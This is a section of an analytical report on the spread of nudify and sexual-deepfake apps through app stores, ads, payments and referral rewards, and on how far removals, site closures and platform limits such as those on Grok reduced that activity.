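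App stores carried nudify apps and promoted them. In January 2026, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) listed 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, although both companies prohibit them. In October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found 135 that could be downloaded from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and both stores showed those accounts ads for such apps. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, but the searches included general photo and video tools, so the total doesn't measure how many people made nude images.

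### What happened when companies closed a route

After the January report, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple removed 25, according to Android Authority. The October search found many more apps, but it used a broader list of terms and tested teenagers' accounts, so the two totals don't show how quickly apps returned. Tech Transparency Project also found that removed apps still worked on phones that already had them, so removal made it harder for the apps to gain new users but didn't stop existing users.

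Some developers also learned to get past the stores' checks. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 linked apps and web domains that often posed as ordinary services, such as language lessons. A server controlled whether each user saw the explicit version, and arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms was apparently one trigger. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 of the apps.

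These apps accepted Apple Pay and Google Pay. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general had asked both services, along with card companies and PayPal, to stop processing payments for such tools. The request evidently didn't stop the apps from using the two services, but this doesn't show what would happen if the companies refused all such payments.

Cutting the reward for recruitment seems to have had a clearer effect. In October 2025, the most mentioned app in the Reddit data changed its terms so that it could end rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. However, some users moved to other apps, and fewer mentions don't necessarily mean that fewer people used the app.

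Closing a central website had less effect on activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. About a week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared deepfake activity on three other sites with the level expected from trends in other sexual content there. Sharing and requests stayed at or above that level on all three.

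This fits the idea that users moved elsewhere, but on one site the increase began before either event. The study measured images and requests on forums rather than use of nudify apps. It ended in September 2025, before platforms had to start removing reported images in May 2026, so it doesn't show that enforcement would fail.

When Civitai, a site that hosts AI models, banned models of real people in spring 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face. In late 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour on the social network X. X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers in January 2026, but Ding and colleagues note that other users could similarly still make such images elsewhere, through Grok's website and app.

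### Thresholds or central channels?

Central channels, such as advertising and search, explain the wide reach of these apps better than thresholds do. A single advertisement or search result can bring someone to an app that none of their friends use. People can also use the app privately, so their contacts see little of that use. Referral links spread from user to user, but one link can be enough to recruit someone, which is closer to simple contagion.

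Thresholds might still matter in particular groups. A student might hesitate to make such images until several classmates have done so and treated it as a joke. The clusters of cases in schools fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if one student had shown the app to others, or if many students had seen the same advertisement. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when each student started and whose use they had seen.

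The channels are hard to use as a means of control because there are so many of them. An app removed from a store can still reach people through a website, an advertisement or a chat group. Action against one route at a time is therefore a poor test of what would happen if search engines, stores, advertisers and payment companies all acted together. US law rarely requires them to. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on these images and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies rather than individuals.
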